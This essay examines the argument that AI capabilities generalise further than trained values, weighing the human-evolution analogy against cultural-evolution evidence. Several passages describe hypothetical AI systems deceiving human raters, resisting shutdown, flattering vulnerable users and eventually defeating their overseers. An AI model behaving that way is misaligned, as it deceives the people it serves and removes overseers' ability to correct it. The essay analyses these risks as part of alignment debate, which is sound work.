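# Gene-Culture Coevolution and the Claim That AI Capabilities Generalise Further Than Trained Values

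## What is the argument from human evolution to AI?

Gene-culture coevolution is the process in which genes affect what people learn from one another, while the practices they learn change which genes spread. In the usual example, some peoples began to keep cattle, and genes for digesting milk in adulthood then became common among their descendants. Biologists and anthropologists study this process to explain human evolution, and some AI researchers have drawn a forecast from the same history. They argue that a trained system's abilities will spread to situations unlike those of its training, while the values trained into it will not. They cite humans as a precedent. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, and in the researchers' view, Moon rockets show that human abilities extended to new situations, while contraception shows that the goal of reproduction did not.

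The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Both published the argument in 2022, Yudkowsky in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism, and Soares in the post *A central AI alignment problem*. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Soares's post describes a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not.

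### The terms

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their carriers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Nobody steers it, and it has no single direction. Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* illustrates this with foxes and rabbits. Selection favours genes that make foxes better at catching rabbits and, at the same time, genes that make rabbits better at escaping.

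Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well a gene spreads through its carrier's offspring and through relatives whom the carrier helps. Relatives count because they carry copies of the same genes. A woman past childbearing can still raise her inclusive fitness by looking after her grandchildren, since each carries about a quarter of her genes.

Innate drives are motives that develop largely from the genome, such as hunger, pain, lust and attachment to children. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a squirrel that hides nuts because it has an urge to do so. The squirrel doesn't need to know that winter is coming or that surviving winter helps spread its genes. Such drives often respond to a narrow cue. Yudkowsky and Soares note that beavers plug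 holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent.

Culture is information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by imitation, teaching or other social learning. A child who learns from its parents to soak bitter acorns before eating them has acquired culture. Cumulative culture is knowledge that has built up beyond what one person could work out in a lifetime, such as the knowledge needed to build a Moon rocket.

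Developers train present-day AI systems by gradient descent. A language model starts with billions of random numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, such as "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Gradient descent then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the measured error and η is a small step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further with rewards, for instance for answers that people approve of.

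Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in human evolution and AI training. In each, an outer process (natural selection, gradient descent) shapes an inner learner (a brain, a trained network) according to some criterion. They also describe machines as "wanting" things, without implying that machines have feelings. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that a chess program wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes opportunities.

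### The argument in steps

Put together from the two texts of 2022, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Those apes came to eat because they were hungry and to mate because it felt good. They did not calculate the effect on their fitness, and could not have done so.
3. Their descendants' abilities then spread far beyond anything selection had tested, to rockets and condoms among other things.
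4. Their motives did not turn towards fitness, even once people understood what fitness was.
5. Gradient descent, like natural selection, is an outer process that shapes a learner by its results.
6. So when the abilities of an AI system spread far beyond its training, the good behaviour that training seemed to instil will not spread with them.

On the third step, Soares says that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. A general ability to reason, selected for other uses, was enough. He likewise expects an AI system to master physics or bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled work.

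People are now clever enough to grasp the real objective, but they have not adopted it. The fourth step therefore counters the suggestion that apes followed crude drives only because they were too simple to grasp the objective, and that a cleverer creature would adopt it. Soares observes that cleverer people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their liking for good meals with a calculation about offspring.

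Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence on this point in the book's supplement, on a page about why an AI might depart from its training target. When sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, few people rushed to donate. They also report an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year who each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than fifteen hundred people, about 51 per cent accepted, and at a price of $10,000 about 30 per cent did. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to about 21,739 children, a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child receives only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the equivalent is nearer 43,500 ordinary children, which makes people's indifference more striking. The poll is weak evidence, since the respondents were largely Yudkowsky's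 own followers, and he and Soares advise against taking it too seriously. The sperm banks are better evidence because they concern what people did with a real offer.

Most critics of the argument focus on its fifth step, which extends it from biology to machines. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness because early humans had no such concept, whereas a language model learns early what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean. Yudkowsky anticipated and dismissed this kind of objection in *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that humanity is the one observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and that people who explain it away usually prefer data that do not include the phenomenon at all. That is a fair reason to look at human evolution, but one case cannot show which of its features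 produced the outcome, so the argument also needs an account of the mechanism.

### Why abilities would spread and goals would not

The mechanism Yudkowsky proposes is that reality "hits back" at false beliefs and does not hit back at goals.

A learner that believes heavy stones fall much faster than light ones will mispredict what happens when it drops them, throws them or builds with them, and further learning can reduce each of these errors. The corrected belief will also fit the learner's other true beliefs, because they all describe the same world. A faulty way of forming beliefs produces errors in many domains at once, and training in any of them helps correct it. Very different kinds of training should therefore converge on roughly the same habits of sound reasoning, and those habits will work in domains the learner has never encountered. One contributor to the forum discussion *Why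 would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared to the second thing?* gives the example of getting a good model of the world economy into an AI system. One would give the system the means to find out facts about the economy, rather than a long list of facts to recite, and accuracy would follow. Preferences do not arise in this way, so somebody has to specify them directly.

Suppose two goals, *G* and *H*, recommend the same action in every situation that occurs in training. The measured error is the same under both, so gradient descent, which follows only differences in error, does not push the system from one to the other. Outside training, the two goals may recommend opposite actions. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It could equally have acquired a preference for red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the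 owner, since any of these would get the barn painted.

On this account, the outer process instils whichever motive it can reach most easily. Natural selection could connect a sweet taste to an existing reward system far more easily than it could build in a concept of nutrition. The taste served well enough in the ancestral environment, where sweet things were mostly nourishing.

Soares pictures the asymmetry between capabilities and values by comparing good reasoning to a well. A system pushed far enough in almost any direction slides in, because the principles of good reasoning are as simple and general as those of arithmetic, which are the same whether one is counting apples or people. In this picture, what the system uses its reasoning for is a free parameter, and no comparable well draws that parameter towards what the developers intended.

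Soares adds that the slide towards greater capability will damage any existing alignment. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in games and simulations. It trains the system not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. The lesson against self-deception generalises well because it teaches the system to think accurately. The lesson about shutdown does not, because a system will achieve more of nearly any goal if it keeps running, and a better reasoner is more likely to work this out. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a machine arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems, but it is unlikely to survive once the machine understands addition.

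An obvious reply is that human trainers, unlike nature, can see when an AI has behaved badly and correct it. Yudkowsky answers that their judgement is a poor substitute for reality. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system trained on their ratings learns those errors too. A capable system could also earn a good rating by deceiving the rater, and the training signal would be the same as if it had behaved well.

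The contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp than the slogan suggests. People held false beliefs about disease for thousands of years while dying of it, because reality corrects a belief only where the learner can trace the consequences. Training also corrects goals that lead to visibly bad behaviour in the situations it covers. The asymmetry is therefore strongest far outside those situations, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on powerful systems having to act there. He argues that they will, because nobody can run a million practice attempts at a task where failure is dangerous or very expensive, so any system that performs such a task must rely on what it learned elsewhere.

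### Three meanings of "values"

The premises refer to what humans were shaped for, what moves them and what they care about, which are three different things that are easy to confuse. The selection criterion is what the outer process rewards, whether or not the creature has any notion of it. In humans, this is inclusive genetic fitness. Innate drives are the motives that the genome installs. Learned values are what a person comes to care about through experience and upbringing. With food, for example, the criterion favours whatever diet leaves the most surviving kin, the drive is a liking for sweet and fatty food, and a learned value might be a vegetarian's refusal to eat meat.

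Whether human values "failed to generalise" depends heavily on which of these one means. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare the selection criterion with what people now pursue, and find a wide gap. Some critics deny that the gap is so wide, or that fitness is the right yardstick. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that fitness was never among the apes' motives, so it was not a value that could generalise or fail to. Instead, the correlation between following one's drives and leaving descendants weakened after a distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped a creature and those in which it now acts.

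The conclusion nearly reverses if we consider innate drives instead. The human liking for sugar carried over very well from wild fruit to supermarket food, which is why it now works against health.

Learned values raise a different question, whether what parents and teachers instil will last when the pupil becomes more powerful or moves to a very different environment. The 2022 texts hardly discuss it, though the supplement concedes in a note that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings, so drives do not always determine behaviour. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because it is far from obvious whether the values that developers train into a model correspond to the selection criterion, the evolved drives or the learned values. A reward signal resembles the selection criterion. A model's settled habit of honesty might be more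 like a drive, or more like the result of an upbringing. Developers also have intentions for the model, which have no counterpart in evolution.

### A claim about speed and a claim about values

The phrase "sharp left turn" combines two predictions, though one could be true without the other. The speed claim is that abilities will jump suddenly. The values claim is that values will fail to follow when abilities spread. Soares makes both in one sentence, writing that alignment will prove shallow "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward.

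Quintin Pope states the speed claim clearly in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, though he rejects it. Evolution built a learner much faster than itself, and human civilisation then gained abilities very quickly by evolutionary standards. The claim is that training will likewise create something inside the AI that learns far faster than gradient descent can teach it. Soares's argument does not depend on AI systems rewriting their own code, since he notes that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. His evidence is that the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo carried by any animal rose sharply after humans arrived.

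Yudkowsky's own chronology implies that a rapid gain in ability need not bring an immediate failure of values. He puts the rise of modern humans at about 50,000 years ago and the start of farming some 40,000 years later, and holds that people's behaviour still served reproductive fitness at that point. That changed later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one quick burst. If he is right, abilities grew fast, by the standards of genetic change, for four fifths of the period while behaviour went on serving fitness. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that an AI system may look safe until late in the process.

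The speed claim and the values claim need different evidence. Assessing the speed claim means examining how quickly human technology outran genetic change and why, and whether measured AI abilities climb steadily or in leaps. A perfectly smooth curve would count against a sudden jump but would not be evidence for or against the values claim. Testing the values claim requires cases where a learner has become more capable, has met situations unlike those that shaped it, and has then either kept or lost the behaviour its training was meant to produce.

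In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ordinary good conduct cannot show whether an AI cares about helping, because an AI whose odd drives happen to coincide with helpfulness would act the same way on a typical day. They look to edge cases instead, and find them worrying. Carlsmith agrees that edge cases are informative, but argues that if bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in such situations must be evidence that it is easier. He thinks worried observers tend to record only the bad behaviour.

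Soares admits that little would change his mind. He is not reassured by a model that answers moral questions as well as it answers any others, because knowing the right answer differs from acting on it. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he cannot name these thresholds in advance. He also admits that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. In defence of this position, the forum review *Sharp Left Turn* stresses that the idea was always a claim about mechanism, not just an observation that abilities have so far generalised better than alignment. That is true of Soares's post, but it means the forecast depends on a mechanism for which humans are the only worked example.

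The two claims also have different consequences. If values fail to follow but abilities grow slowly, people may notice the failure and repair it, one generation of systems at a time. This is why several readers suspect that the case for catastrophe depends on a jump. Clara Collier reviewed the 2025 book unfavourably in *More Was Possible*, and in a later exchange she maintained that its core premise needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book for so clean a break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too strong to stop. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares hold that alignment would fail under gradual progress too. That tension prompted the forum question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive rise in AI ability). Part of the answer may be that,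 however smoothly ability rises, at some point a system could for the first time defeat its overseers, and nobody can test beforehand how it will behave when it can. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier methods at that point to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. The comparison shows why a slow rise would not remove all the danger, but it gives no reason to expect that methods that had worked until then would fail.

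### The argument in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the evolutionary argument for general readers and shifts its emphasis. The 2022 version focused on the point when an AI's abilities increase sharply and its alignment doesn't keep up, while the book focuses on how strange and unpredictable the drives that training produces in the first place will be.

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers run a process that adjusts billions of weights, but they understand the result about as well as parents understand how their child's DNA will turn into behaviour. Selecting for friendly conduct therefore gives them no direct control over the motives behind it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book illustrates this with the sweetener sucralose. Early humans who sought energy-rich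 food were more likely to survive, but selection produced an enjoyment of sweetness. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they made sucralose, which provides the sweetness without the energy. An AI trained to win human approval might similarly end up pursuing something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. The peacock's tail, which burdens the bird and makes it conspicuous to predators, illustrates that chance also affects what selection produces.

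In another illustration, an alien tries to predict what humans will like to eat, knowing only how evolution trained their taste. It might guess bear fat with honey and salt flakes, a rich source of chemical energy, but it would not predict ice cream. Yudkowsky concludes that knowing how an AI was trained does not reveal what it will want. Somebody later prepared the dish and reported on it under the title *And it was surprisingly good*. One tasting is weak evidence, but it suggests that the alien was roughly right about humans' innate drives. It could not foresee the product that humans would invent to satisfy them.

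The supplement also claims a present-day example. Training has often reinforced language models for flattering their users, and the models now flatter even people at risk of psychosis, for whom flattery is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to the squirrel's urge to hoard. They say that the training data fitted "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" equally well, and that the models learned the second. This resembles the barn example, but in a system that people use every day. It supports the values claim better than the food examples do because it involves gradient descent itself. People have also noticed this failure, and they can still retrain the models.

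Carlsmith reconstructs the book's argument from three premises: AIs built with current methods will acquire a complicated mix of alien drives; what such an AI most wants will be a world worthless by human standards; and a superintelligent AI will be able to get what it most wants. The conclusion is that building a superintelligent AI will end in such a world. The human precedent bears mainly on the first premise. Carlsmith has some doubts about that premise but largely grants it, because he thinks the argument fails at a later step. He argues that an AI with odd motives can still be safe if it reliably refuses to deceive or overpower people in the situations it actually meets, much as an image classifier can be dependable without seeing pictures as people do. Kraus objects to the precedent itself, because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, inspect the partly evolved ape, devise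 a test and change the procedure.

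## How did culture let human abilities outrun genetic change?

The engineers behind the Moon landings relied on mathematics, metallurgy and tool skills they had learned from people who had learned them from others, and most of that knowledge was older than anyone on the project. For this reason, researchers who study human evolution give much of the credit to cumulative culture, whereas Soares credits a general ability to reason that selection had favoured for other uses. How cumulative culture works, and how fast, bears directly on the claim that human abilities leapt ahead of genetic evolution.

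### How knowledge accumulates

Cultural accumulation begins when people copy skills from one another. Genes pass only from parent to child, once a generation, but a person can learn a fishing technique from an uncle, a neighbour or a friend of the same age, and the technique can spread through a whole population within a few years. People can also change a technique on purpose and pass on the new version, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful.

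The spread of a new practice depends heavily on whom people copy. Fogarty and Kandler (2020) use a simple model of this in *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation*. A population has *N* people and two ways of doing something, one old and one new. At each step, one person dies and a newcomer picks somebody to copy. If *i* people use the new way and the newcomer picks at random, the chance of copying it is *i*/*N*. If newcomers favour successful people, the chance becomes *fi*/(*fi* + *g*(*N* − *i*)), where *f* and *g* are the benefits of the new and old ways.

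Copying successful people helps a good practice spread. Suppose that ten villagers in a hundred use a new net that catches twice as many fish. A newcomer who copies at random takes up the net 10 per cent of the time, and one who favours success does so 18 per cent of the time. People also tend to follow the majority more than in proportion to its size, which Fogarty and Kandler represent by raising each share to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, only 3.6 per cent of newcomers would take up the net, so conformity works against a rare invention. Once ninety villagers use the net, however, 96 per cent of newcomers adopt it, so conformity helps to keep a practice that has become common.

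Even among people who copy success, most good inventions die out. If the old technique has a benefit of 1 and the new one a benefit of *f*, then in the model one person's invention has a chance of (1 − 1/*f*)/(1 − 1/*f*^*N*) of spreading to all *N* people. In a village of 100, that is about 9 per cent for a 10 per cent improvement, compared with 1 per cent for an invention with no advantage. If ten people already happen to use the better technique, its chance rises to about 61 per cent. A people with many unusual techniques is therefore better placed when its surroundings change, because one of them may turn out to be what it needs.

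The last step is retention, in which the next learner starts from the improved net and may improve it again. After enough generations, the net is better than any one person could have devised. Researchers have reproduced this process with chains of volunteers who pass on paper aeroplanes, baskets or solutions to puzzles. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk and when groups are larger, but accumulation strictly requires only that people copy the solutions that worked.

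### Abilities that nobody understands

If selective copying is enough, a population should be able to acquire a skill that none of its members can explain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a starchy root that releases cyanide. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid to drink, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate symptoms such as vomiting, but leave enough cyanide to cause serious illness over many years. A cook who skipped the tedious steps would save hours, notice nothing wrong for a long time, and have little reason to connect a later illness with the shortcut. Traders carried the plant to Africa without the method, and chronic cyanide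 poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

In this case, an inquisitive cook who trusts the evidence does worse than one who follows tradition. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* suggests why people might have evolved to copy so trustingly. It reports a tournament between strategies for copying and improving behaviour. Trying to improve a practice was rarely worthwhile while the practice was still crude. In a highly refined culture, an individual seldom finds anything better than existing practices, so blind copying can be the best strategy.

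Manioc processing is suggestive evidence, but nobody recorded how it arose, and an early cook may have understood more than later ones. An experiment with students in Lille tested the idea under controlled conditions. The students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each saw the previous student's last two settings and results, then had five attempts, and their pay depended partly on how well the next student did. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, since closer weights make it easier to spin, and on whether they are arranged off-centre, which can give it a better start. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would win.

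The first students in the chains got the wheel to an average speed of 123.6 metres an hour on their last attempt. The fifth students reached 145.7, close to the maximum possible speed of about 154. But the students' average score on the ten questions testing understanding of the wheel barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.47.

In a second set of fourteen chains, students could also write down a theory for their successors. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the first set. Most theories mentioned only one of the two factors, or neither. Students who inherited a one-factor theory mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other.

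The experiment does not show that reasoning is useless. The students did not place the weights at random, and many of their wheels had a sensible centre of mass from the start, so some intuition about motion guided their search. A wheel with four weights is also much simpler than a bow or a kayak. The result does show that good performance is poor evidence of understanding, even after a few rounds of copying.

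This complicates the use of the Moon landing as evidence that human abilities generalise. Rocket engineers reasoned and used physical theory that they understood, but they also had years of schooling in exactly the skills they needed. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope describes science as a process by which humanity keeps extending its own training data to new domains. On that view, people with Stone Age brains mastered orbital mechanics by learning knowledge that many generations had built up. Their brains had to be general enough to learn it, which supports Soares's position. But each brain had to generalise much less on its own than the comparison between savannah and Moon implies.

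### How much faster is culture than biological evolution?

Nearly everyone in the debate assumes that culture changes faster than genes, though for a long time nobody had measured the difference systematically. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The artefact rates came mostly from North America and covered such things as the width of stone spear and arrow points, the thickness of pots and the bore of clay pipes. He expressed both kinds of rate in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

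rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. For example, if the average spear point grew from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the rate would be ln(1.1)/0.0001, or about 950 darwins.

The artefacts changed at an average rate of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but these averages are misleading. Change appears slower when measured over a longer interval, because short-term movements in opposite directions cancel out. If a bird's beak grows during a drought and shrinks again afterwards, a measurement over one year may show rapid change and a measurement over twenty years may show none. Perreault showed that the same is true of artefacts. He therefore fitted a line to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval for each set of data, and compared the two lines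 at equal intervals.

The lines meet at an interval of about a month. Over one year, the typical artefact changes by 2.2 per cent and the typical animal by about 1.5 per cent, so culture is 1.5 times as fast. Over a thousand years, the artefact changes by 42 per cent and the animal by 6 per cent, and culture is 5.7 times as fast. Culture's advantage comes mostly from changes that keep adding up over long periods.

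These ratios understate the difference for a species as slow-breeding as humans. Many of the fast-changing animals in the sample are short-lived and pass through many generations in the time a human takes to grow up. Perreault also calculated change per generation, assuming a human generation of twenty years and leaving out the fossils. His coefficients for that comparison imply that culture changes roughly forty times as fast as biological evolution over one human generation.

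Even forty times may be too low, because the method misses the most dramatic changes. Perreault could use only traits with a measurable size, and only populations that had stayed in one place, because archaeologists often cannot tell a sudden change of customs from the arrival of a different people. His data would show a gradual widening of spear points, but not the replacement of spears by guns. More importantly for the argument about AI, the rates measure change in general rather than gains in ability, since a change in the thickness of a pot need not make it a better pot. Perreault leaves open whether the figures extend to institutions or to information technology. He warns against assuming that culture always moves quickly, noting that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for almost 700 years.

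### Pope's estimate

Pope arrives at a far larger number by counting steps of learning. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts twenty years. There are 31,536,000 seconds in a year, so one brain makes

2 × 31,536,000 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that natural selection takes to act once. Pope then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. Dividing by 10,000 leaves about 126,000, from which he concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He regards this as conservative, because a single update to a brain probably accumulates information more efficiently than a single round of selection.

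The arithmetic is right, but it treats one update to a brain and one generation of selection as equivalent units. An update slightly changes the connections in one person's brain. A generation of selection changes the frequencies of many genes across a whole population, depending on who survived and had children. Nobody has shown that the two carry similar amounts of information, or that the information is equally useful.

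The result also depends on the fraction that Pope assumes. Culture would be about 126 times as fast as genes if one part in ten million survived, but it would have no advantage at one part in 1.26 billion. Such low fractions are not absurd, because much of what people learn adds nothing new to the group's shared knowledge. Children spend years learning to walk and talk, as their parents did, and adults remember many things that are of no use to anyone else.

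Perreault's data cannot settle the matter because he measured the sizes of objects, while Pope is concerned with knowledge. But they show how much two reasonable measures can differ. In Perreault's main comparison, culture's advantage grows roughly as the fifth root of the interval. Extending his lines to a million years would give an advantage of only about 22 times. The claim that culture changes faster than genes is well supported, but there is no single number for how much faster.

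A deeper problem is that Pope's calculation gives much the same answer for any large-brained species that learns from its elders. Early humans also had brains that updated constantly, and they passed on some of what they knew. If the rate of brain updates determined how fast culture develops, their technology should have advanced quickly too, but it hardly changed for most of prehistory.

### Why did human culture take off?

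Pope attributes the late start to the loss of learning at death. In other animals, he argues, each generation performs billions of steps of learning, but only a slight change in gene frequencies remains after it dies. Once humans could pass a good part of their learning to their children, that learning began to accumulate. On this account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, with no sudden jump, but the improvement made little difference until people could keep what they learned.

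Critics of Pope reply that learning was never simply lost. Animals pass information to their young through imitation and teaching, and in other ways, such as hormones in the womb and changes to the surroundings, like a beaver's dam. The evidence for animal traditions is good. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that archaeologists have traced chimpanzees' use of stone hammers to crack nuts back more than 4,000 years. Some traditions change as they pass from one animal to another. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to clean off the sand. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports that within ten years macaques were also washing the potatoes in the sea between bites, and by the 1980s some were digging private pools out of sight of thieves.

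The critics add that monkeys have many neurons that respond both to their own actions and to the same actions in others, which suggests they have plenty of capacity for imitation. If simply retaining more learning brought such large and easy gains, they argue, many species should have evolved to do it long ago. They see culture as a second evolutionary process. Practices vary, spread from brain to brain and outlive the people who hold them, so a population is in effect constantly searching for better ones. The results of this search include fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. The process took off in humans when useful practices began to spread faster than they died out, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person.

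Pope argues that older channels between generations, such as imitation, were already carrying as much learned information as they could. They gave each generation of animals a fixed head start, whereas human culture could pass on more and more. The critics doubt that the channels were full, and suggest that humans may have found a better way to use them. Symbolic language, for instance, could have let people take in far more information through the same eyes and ears, much as modems let old telephone lines carry more data.

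The disagreement affects how surprising a jump in abilities would be. If human abilities jumped because culture began to preserve learning that had been wasted, the gain was large but could happen only once, and we can look for similar waste elsewhere. If they jumped because of a particular discovery, the change might have come suddenly to creatures whose brains had long seemed unremarkable.

### What the archaeological record shows

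Archaeologists can test parts of both accounts, because stone tools preserve evidence of the steps that went into making them. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of toolmaking over that period. They listed 33 possible steps and recorded which ones each of 62 toolmaking methods involved. For comparison, they estimated how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the efforts of inexperienced human toolmakers, and experiments in which stone broke more or less at random.

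ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, which is within the range that needs no cumulative culture. From then until 600,000 years ago it took four to seven steps, at or just above the limit of that range. After 600,000 years ago the number rose quickly to between five and eighteen. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in this part of the Ice Age, on the grounds that hafting stone points onto wooden shafts is extremely hard to learn just by watching.

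Early humans and their relatives probably passed on toolmaking knowledge long before that knowledge began to grow. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple sharp flakes that these toolmakers struck from stones. They found no gap long enough to suggest that anyone had lost the technique and had to invent it again. The oldest site dates from about 2.9 million years ago. If the technique was passed on without a break, toolmakers had been learning from earlier generations for more than two million years before tools became clearly too complex for an individual to invent.

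This long plateau counts against the simplest version of Pope's account, in which knowledge accumulates as soon as learning stops being lost. It fits his later answer better, since a channel that could carry only a few steps would produce such a plateau. It is also a problem for his critics, because if culture was a powerful new search process, it found very little for two million years. Both sides have to assume that our ancestors eventually crossed some threshold, and neither has shown what it was.

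Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, looked for such a threshold in how people taught one another. They listed 103 practices from the Old Stone Age, from stone hammers to eyed needles, and used advice from specialists to judge the simplest kind of teaching that could sustain each one. The earliest required only watching a tolerant expert. Practices that needed some spoken or gestured explanation became prominent between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, and those that learners had to acquire in separate modules came to predominate only after 75,000 years ago. They found no abrupt change in the manner of teaching. This is evidence against a single sudden cause, whether a mutation or the overnight invention of language, although the judgements about teaching are unavoidably indirect.

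A burst of invention need not have had an outside cause. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, modelled a population whose members occasionally make a major invention. Each major invention makes a set of lesser ones possible, and the population also forgets tools at random. The number of tools eventually settles at a level where gains balance losses. That level rises with the square of the population, because a larger group both invents more and forgets less. Very rarely, an invention increases the food supply. If the population then grows by half, its number of tools more than doubles. An invention such as writing can have a similar effect by slowing forgetting.

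The simulated history has long quiet periods and sudden bursts, even though brains and climate never change. The model includes versions of both rival explanations. Writing improves retention, as Pope's account requires, and a major invention is a lucky discovery of the kind his critics propose. The model cannot show which occurred, but it does show that a leap in the archaeological record is not in itself evidence of a leap in intelligence.

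In the earlier stages, however, brains were changing too. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence that tools and bodies evolved together for millions of years, and notes that features of the modern human brain appeared at roughly the time tools became complex. So nobody can say how much of the rise after 600,000 years ago was due to culture alone. The case that culture outran genetic change is much clearer for the last few tens of thousands of years.

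### How sudden was the change?

The following dates give an idea of the pace. Key provides the dates for early stone tools, fire and wooden spears, and Colagè and d'Errico provide those for hafting, ornaments, bows and needles. Each date marks the earliest good evidence, so the practice may be older.

| Years before the present | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Deliberately flaked stone tools |
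| 1.75 million | Hand-axes, worked on both faces |
| 780,000 | Definite use of fire |
| 500,000 | Stone points hafted to wooden shafts |
| 400,000 | Wooden spears and structures |
| 140,000 | Shells and other natural objects worn as ornaments |
| 65,000 | Bows and arrows |
| 45,000 | Eyed needles |
| about 12,000 | Farming |
| about 5,000 | Writing |
| 57 | People on the Moon |

The practices that Colagè and d'Errico list appeared at an accelerating rate. Seven were present at the start of their record, 3.3 million years ago, and only eleven more appeared over the next 2.7 million years, or one every 245,000 years on average. Another 33 appeared between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, or one every 15,000 years, and 52 more appeared after that, or one in less than 2,000 years.

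These figures may overstate how much cultural change sped up. Archaeologists have sorted recent finds into finer categories than old ones, and the list has ten kinds of picture and carving from the last 100,000 years. Wood, leather and fibre rot, so early skills are easy to miss. Colagè and d'Errico checked whether practices that preserve badly tend to have later dates and found no significant relationship, which supports the order of events, though not every date. Perreault's work suggests that recent culture also looks faster than it was simply because archaeologists can measure recent changes over shorter intervals. But this measurement effect could hardly explain a more than hundredfold difference in the rate of new practices, and it doesn't affect the example of rockets.

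Whether this was a sudden jump depends on the timescale. It was very quick compared with genetic change. Only about 600 generations separate the first farmers from the first astronauts, and their brains were much alike. But nearly all of the change was too slow for the people living through it to notice. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and lived entirely without farming for some 96 per cent of that time. Populations also made the later transitions separately and at different dates, and many steps depended on earlier ones.

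The delay matters for the speed claim. The flight records that Soares cites did rise sharply after humans arrived, but people first flew in 1783, in balloons, after more than 99.9 per cent of the species' history to date had passed. Humans had brains capable of learning to fly hundreds of thousands of years before they flew, and in that time they slowly accumulated knowledge that no single brain could have supplied.

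## Did culture override the motives that genes installed, or work through them?

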